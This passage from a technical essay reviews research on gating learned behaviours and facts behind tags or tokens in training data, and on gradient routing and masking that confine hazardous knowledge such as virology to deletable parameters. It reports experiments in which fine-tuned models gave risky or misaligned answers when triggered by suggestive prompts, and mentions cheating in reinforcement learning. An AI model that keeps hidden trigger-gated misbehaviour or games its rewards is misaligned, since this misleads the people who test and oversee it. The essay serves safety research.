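Their measure of how closely a prompt's activations resemble those from training had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. For similarity in meaning, measured by a separate text-comparison model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, on writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activations and weakly negative for similarity in meaning. A prompt can therefore produce activations similar to those from training even when a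 person would see little resemblance between the texts.

Learned behaviour can also appear without a suggestive prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which replaces the instruction with an invented word, measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's activations towards recklessness when there was no system prompt. The further they had moved, the more the trait appeared without the word, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.94 across six combinations of model and task.

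In the two-parameter model, a suggestive prompt brings back part of *γb*, while a general shift in the activations corresponds to *a*. A tag can therefore gate a behaviour to varying degrees, and a low rate under ordinary prompts is weak evidence that the behaviour is confined to the tag. Testers also need prompts that resemble the tagged text in subject, format and wording.

A new token doesn't avoid the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents, which described AI systems that misbehave only in a mode marked by a special token. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that put it in this mode.

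They tested the model on new requests for advice and on broader questions about its behaviour, always without the token:

| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Without the documents or the token, risky advice appeared 49% of the time and broader misbehaviour 41% of the time. The word "quarantine" alone, which is part of the token's name, therefore undid nearly all the protection. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%.

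### A hypothesis about traits and facts

In these experiments, models didn't show the learned behaviours when the tag was absent. DOCTAG, however, preceded factual claims, and models still believed those claims without the tag. The two-parameter model suggests that behaviours may be easier to tie to a tag because ordinary text contradicts them but doesn't address the facts. This hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence is indirect and some of it points against the hypothesis.

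The best support comes from training on a mix of good and bad examples. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone makes it misbehave on many subjects. When Dubiński and colleagues replaced 10% of the code with ordinary helpful conversations, the model misbehaved on ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a string of Python code, the rate was 25%. Although the training data had no tags, some contradicting examples were enough for the model to use the code format as one.

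Subject matter can have the same effect. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous recipes for fish, and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Developers can also add contradictions deliberately. Dymkiewicz and colleagues started with data where 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5%, the clean examples, showed only the wanted one. They repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training data, and put varied prompts before them, including some that negated the inoculation instruction. Across five pairs of traits, the unwanted trait then appeared under other prompts no more often than in a model trained only on clean examples, and the wanted trait became stronger.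 Using one neutral prompt for all the clean examples restored the wanted trait about as well but suppressed the unwanted one less.

The unwanted trait spread further as more bad examples were mistakenly sorted into the clean set, while clean examples sorted into the bad set did little harm. If the same holds for pretraining, a classifier that misses text it should flag would weaken the gate more than one that flags too much.

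However, a trait can stay behind the tag without contradicting examples. In the experiment with Spanish capitals, all the answers were in Spanish, and the trait still stayed behind the instruction. Riché and Warncke's irrelevant prompts also held traits back when no training example contradicted those traits. These models had learned from ordinary English text earlier, but the training mixture no longer contained any to counteract the new trait.

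The closest thing to a direct test comes from work on the quarantine token, in which O'Brien and colleagues used the same examples to teach a harmful behaviour and a harmless style. They made versions of the dangerous advice in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English and in verse. All four styles appeared to some degree without the token, with German and Shakespearean English appearing about as often as after ordinary inoculation prompting. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the models' skill at following precise instructions rose about equally with and without the token.

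The two cases differed in that the documents had linked the token to misbehaviour but not to German. Contradiction can't explain the difference, since ordinary conversations contradict German answers to English questions at least as plainly as they contradict reckless advice. Some of the effect didn't depend on the link to misbehaviour, though. Documents in which the token only made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing, still lowered risky advice by about 9 percentage points on average and broader misbehaviour by about 13. Documents about unsafe behaviour lowered them by about 32 and 20 points. Putting the same words in the system prompt without any such documents had no effect. The results also depended heavily on the set-up, and the method didn't work reliably in a model with 30 billion parameters.

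The experiment covers a trait, some styles and a skill, but no invented facts. Facts may therefore still carry over when the tag is absent for another reason, because a tag can account for a manner of writing but can't supply a fact such as a birthplace. The count in bits and the cipher experiment both fit this explanation, and neither requires ordinary text to contradict anything.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by putting facts and traits behind the same meaningless tag, in equal numbers of documents, and varying whether untagged text contradicts them:

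| | Untagged text contradicts it | Untagged text is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Flagged posts say Tilbrook was born in Tromsø, and news stories say Bergen | Only flagged posts give her birthplace |
| Trait | Insulting the user | Answering an invented kind of riddle in rhyme, when no untagged page contains such a riddle |

If contradiction is what matters, both items in the left-hand column should appear only with the tag, and both in the right-hand column should also appear without it. If traits are easier to tie to the tag for some other reason, the rhymes should also appear only with the tag, and the false birthplace might still appear without it.

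The answer would matter to developers because flagged text contains both kinds of fact. If the outcome depends on whether other documents contradict the tagged text, a tag should work fairly well on a forum's false rumours, which other pages correct, but badly on the steps for making a toxin, which the rest of the corpus probably leaves out.

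## What happens when the weights are not shared

If the model can use Agnes Tilbrook's birthplace without the tag because tagged and untagged text share weights, developers should be able to block the transfer by keeping those weights separate. Several recent training methods come close to this. They let flagged text update only a reserved set of parameters, then delete that set after training. The model then answers with the remaining parameters, which the flagged text hardly changed.

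The gradient formula predicts the result. The inner product of two gradients is a sum over parameters, so it splits into a part for the reserved parameters, R, and a part for all the others, S:

change in untagged loss ≈ −η · [g_S(untagged) · g_S(tagged) + g_R(untagged) · g_R(tagged)]

Preventing flagged text from updating S removes the first product, and deleting R undoes the second. No knowledge should then transfer, no matter how similar the two gradients were.

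If no sentence about a fact ever changes a given set of parameters, then almost by definition those parameters don't contain the fact, and deleting the others should remove it from the model. In practice, classifiers miss some text that should be flagged and some parameters stay shared, so only experiments can show how much knowledge remains. The deletion can also damage the rest of the model.

### Gradient routing

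Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed training so that the program can block or rescale the gradient at chosen places in the network, depending on the text. The model still uses all its parameters for each prediction, and only the updates differ. Their method for language models has three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons, with random starting weights, to some of the layers.
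2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the text, but on chosen tokens in flagged documents lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero. The new neurons then do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons and fine-tune very briefly on unflagged text to repair the damage.

They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters and a corpus of simple children's stories. They flagged every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which was 20% of the corpus. For comparison, they trained one model on the corpus without these stories, and another with two MLPs in each layer, one for flagged stories and one for the rest. After training, they deleted the MLPs for flagged stories.

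When the labels covered every forest story, the model that had never seen any was the slowest to learn them. When the labels were incomplete, routing removed more knowledge of forest stories than leaving out the labelled stories did. The separate MLPs did badly in that case, as deleting the MLPs for labelled stories made the model better at predicting forest stories. This happened because the remaining MLPs had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and from far more text overall.

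Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call *absorption*. Once the new neurons have learned features of forest stories from the labelled examples, they also help predict unlabelled forest stories. This leaves less error for the original neurons to correct, so they learn less about forests. Separate MLPs can't do this, because only one is active on each story. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined learning about the word "California" to one number in the model's state, and that number also came to represent words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

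Routing also made the models worse on ordinary stories, and more so when it covered more text. In a model with 700 million parameters, deleting the neurons reserved for virology raised the loss on general web text even more than on virology text. After repair, the virology loss was 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. A jump in loss straight after deletion is therefore poor evidence that the deleted neurons held a particular kind of knowledge.

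### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for flagged text and treats documents in three ways:

| Document | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as flagged | All | Reserved only |
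| Labelled as safe | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on safe text without the reserved parameters teaches the model to manage once they are gone.

They first tried to remove Spanish. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. The embeddings stayed shared, because Spanish uses many tokens that the English stories don't. To imitate a classifier's mistakes, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

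When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model after deletion predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model that had never seen any. The loss calculation corrected for words that deletion had made extremely unlikely, so the result doesn't come from a few very large errors.

To measure how much Spanish the other parameters had learned, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave a curve from the amount of Spanish to the loss on Spanish text. They then found the point on the curve that matched the loss of the masked model after deletion and calculated

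leakage = Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it did as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million). Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. The measure attributes all of the model's remaining Spanish ability to unlabelled text, but labelled Spanish stories also changed the shared embeddings, so if anything it overstates the leakage from unlabelled stories.

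The unlabelled stories could update every parameter, yet the parameters that remained after deletion learned very little Spanish. Weight sharing allowed the knowledge to spread but did not ensure that it would. Shilov and colleagues found that in a masked model, Spanish text produced much larger gradients than English text in the reserved parameters, but gradients of similar size in the other parameters. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. The inner product depends on both.

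Absorption may work less well for single facts. The unlabelled Spanish stories had the same vocabulary and grammar as the labelled ones, so the reserved parameters could already predict much of them. If the classifier missed the only post that named Tilbrook's birthplace, the reserved parameters could not predict "Tromsø". The full error would remain, so the gradient would reach all the parameters. Leakage calculated from the average loss on Spanish text doesn't measure how often this happens.

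### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, as the flagged text. They compared it with two filtered models, one trained without the biology articles and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

Each model's score is the share of the ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss on biology text. A model that scores 15% predicts biology text as well as the ordinary model would after 15% of its training.

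| Model | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | |
| Trained without biology articles | 5% | |
| Trained without biology and related articles | 4% | |
| Masked, default settings | 15% | 1% |
| Masked, with more reserved neurons and some parameters shared | 70% | 12% |

After deletion, the default model did worse on biology than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the biology in articles about other subjects, which the filtered models could learn from. In the masked model, the reserved parameters probably absorbed part of that biology.

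But the default model had learned little biology before the deletion, so there was not much to remove. The version in the last row is a better test of the shared-weights explanation. Its embeddings and the output matrices of its MLPs also learned from the biology articles, and it became fairly good at biology but lost most of this ability when Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved parameters. It still kept more biology ability than the default model did, as the explanation predicts for a model that shares more of its weights. However, the two models also differed in the number of reserved neurons.

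Retraining on biology text tested whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden. The default model needed 92 million tokens to regain the ordinary model's loss, as did the more heavily filtered model. A model whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training needed only 13 million. Some of the knowledge may still have been easy to recover, because the masked model's loss fell faster at first than that of a filtered model with a similar starting loss on general text.

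### Partly shared weights

Developers can also vary how much the weights are shared. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to each MLP for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, but updated the shared parameters only with a set probability, which was one half in their model with 800 million parameters.

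In the two-parameter model with γ = 1, updating *a* only half as often as *b* would leave a third of the answer in *a*. The real model kept much less. After Roland and colleagues deleted the modules, its loss on the four subjects was about the same as for models trained without the text. The modules therefore held far more of the knowledge than their share of the updates would suggest. Absorption might explain this, but Roland and colleagues say they have not investigated it directly.

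When a module's output was turned up gradually from zero to full strength, the model's ability in that subject rose to the ordinary model's level, while its performance on general text didn't change. This is good evidence that the knowledge was in the module.

A tagged model might behave like a model with reserved modules if it developed neurons that were active only after the tag. Those neurons could store facts learned later from tagged documents, even though the tag doesn't block gradients. But a tagged model starts without reserved modules, and nothing restricts updates to those neurons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

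### Models that never saw the flagged text

Filtering the flagged documents out of the training data produces a model that can serve as the baseline for the transfer ratio. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. If they had learned the same material from the rest of the corpus, much less fine-tuning should have brought it out.

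Filtering out whole documents can still leave much of the targeted knowledge in the training data. Rathi and Radford estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to match their largest filtered model on medical text. By this measure, removing individual medical tokens slowed learning about 7,000-fold, while removing whole documents slowed it about 30-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from medical passages in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

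Hints can also survive filtering. In the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues, the model scored 30.1% in Persian on facts it didn't know in English when they had deleted only the sentences stating the fact. It scored 24.4% when they had deleted every mention of the subject.

Real facts are also inefficient test items. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained on full and filtered data. Of the facts that the training text supported, the full model knew only 52 of 601 in one corpus and 261 of 3,221 in another that the filtered model did not, partly because the full models knew few of the facts to begin with. Filtering sometimes improved the answers. For example, without "Warsaw" as a tempting wrong answer, a model might correctly choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

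Average loss on text about a subject is a poor substitute for asking a model factual questions. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a filtered model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. That is too little text to teach much medicine, so the model probably improved mostly by learning how the papers are written. Invented facts like Tilbrook's birthplace avoid both problems.

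### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare a tagged model with a separated one on the same facts. Roland and colleagues trained ordinary, separated and filtered models with up to 5 billion parameters, but none with tags, and they measured loss instead of recall. They mention a method by Ghosal and colleagues (2026) that isolates many individual facts in removable parameters, which is closer to what this comparison needs. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied cheating in reinforcement learning in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, and found that reserved parameters worked better than a training-time instruction in one setting and equally well in another.

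The missing experiment would train four models on the same corpus, with the birthplaces of 500 invented people only in flagged posts:

- The plain model trains on the posts without a tag.
- The tagged model trains on them with a tag and updates all its parameters.
- The separated model trains on the same tagged posts, but they update only reserved parameters, which the experimenter then deletes.
- The filtered model trains without the posts.

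The experimenter would ask all four the same untagged questions, with five towns to choose from. These invented scores show three possible results:

| Model | Shared weights carry the facts | The tag gates the facts | Other text gives hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tagged | 70% | 25% | 70% |
| Separated | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| Filtered | 20% | 20% | 55% |

In the first column, the tagged model knows most of the birthplaces, and preventing the posts from updating the shared weights removes all of that knowledge. In the second, the model learns to use the facts almost only when the tag is present, even though the weights are shared. In the third, the tagged model scores as well as in the first, but untagged text accounts for 35 of its 50 points above chance. An experimenter without the filtered model would mistake those 35 points for transfer.

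If the separated model scored well above the filtered one, some knowledge would have reached the remaining parameters by another route, such as shared embeddings. Knowledge could also reach them because they adapt to the reserved parameters while both are active on ordinary text.

The experimenter should also test the separated model before the deletion, because a model that never learned the birthplaces would score 20% even if the deletion did nothing. All four models should answer questions about other invented people whose birthplaces appear in untagged text. If only the separated model does badly on these, the deletion has damaged its general ability to recall facts. Leaving one post unlabelled for some of the 500 people would show whether absorption works for single facts.

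The experiment can be run on small models, which were enough for Gaber and colleagues to test invented facts, and it could reuse their documents. Confirming differences of a few points would require repeated runs.

A result like the first column would show that a model needs shared weights to use the facts on untagged questions, but not that sharing is enough, since the models with two vocabularies shared every layer and still failed to transfer facts. To find out why some birthplaces transfer and others don't, the experimenter could calculate the overlap between the tagged and untagged gradients for each person during training, and check whether it predicts which questions the tagged model later gets right.
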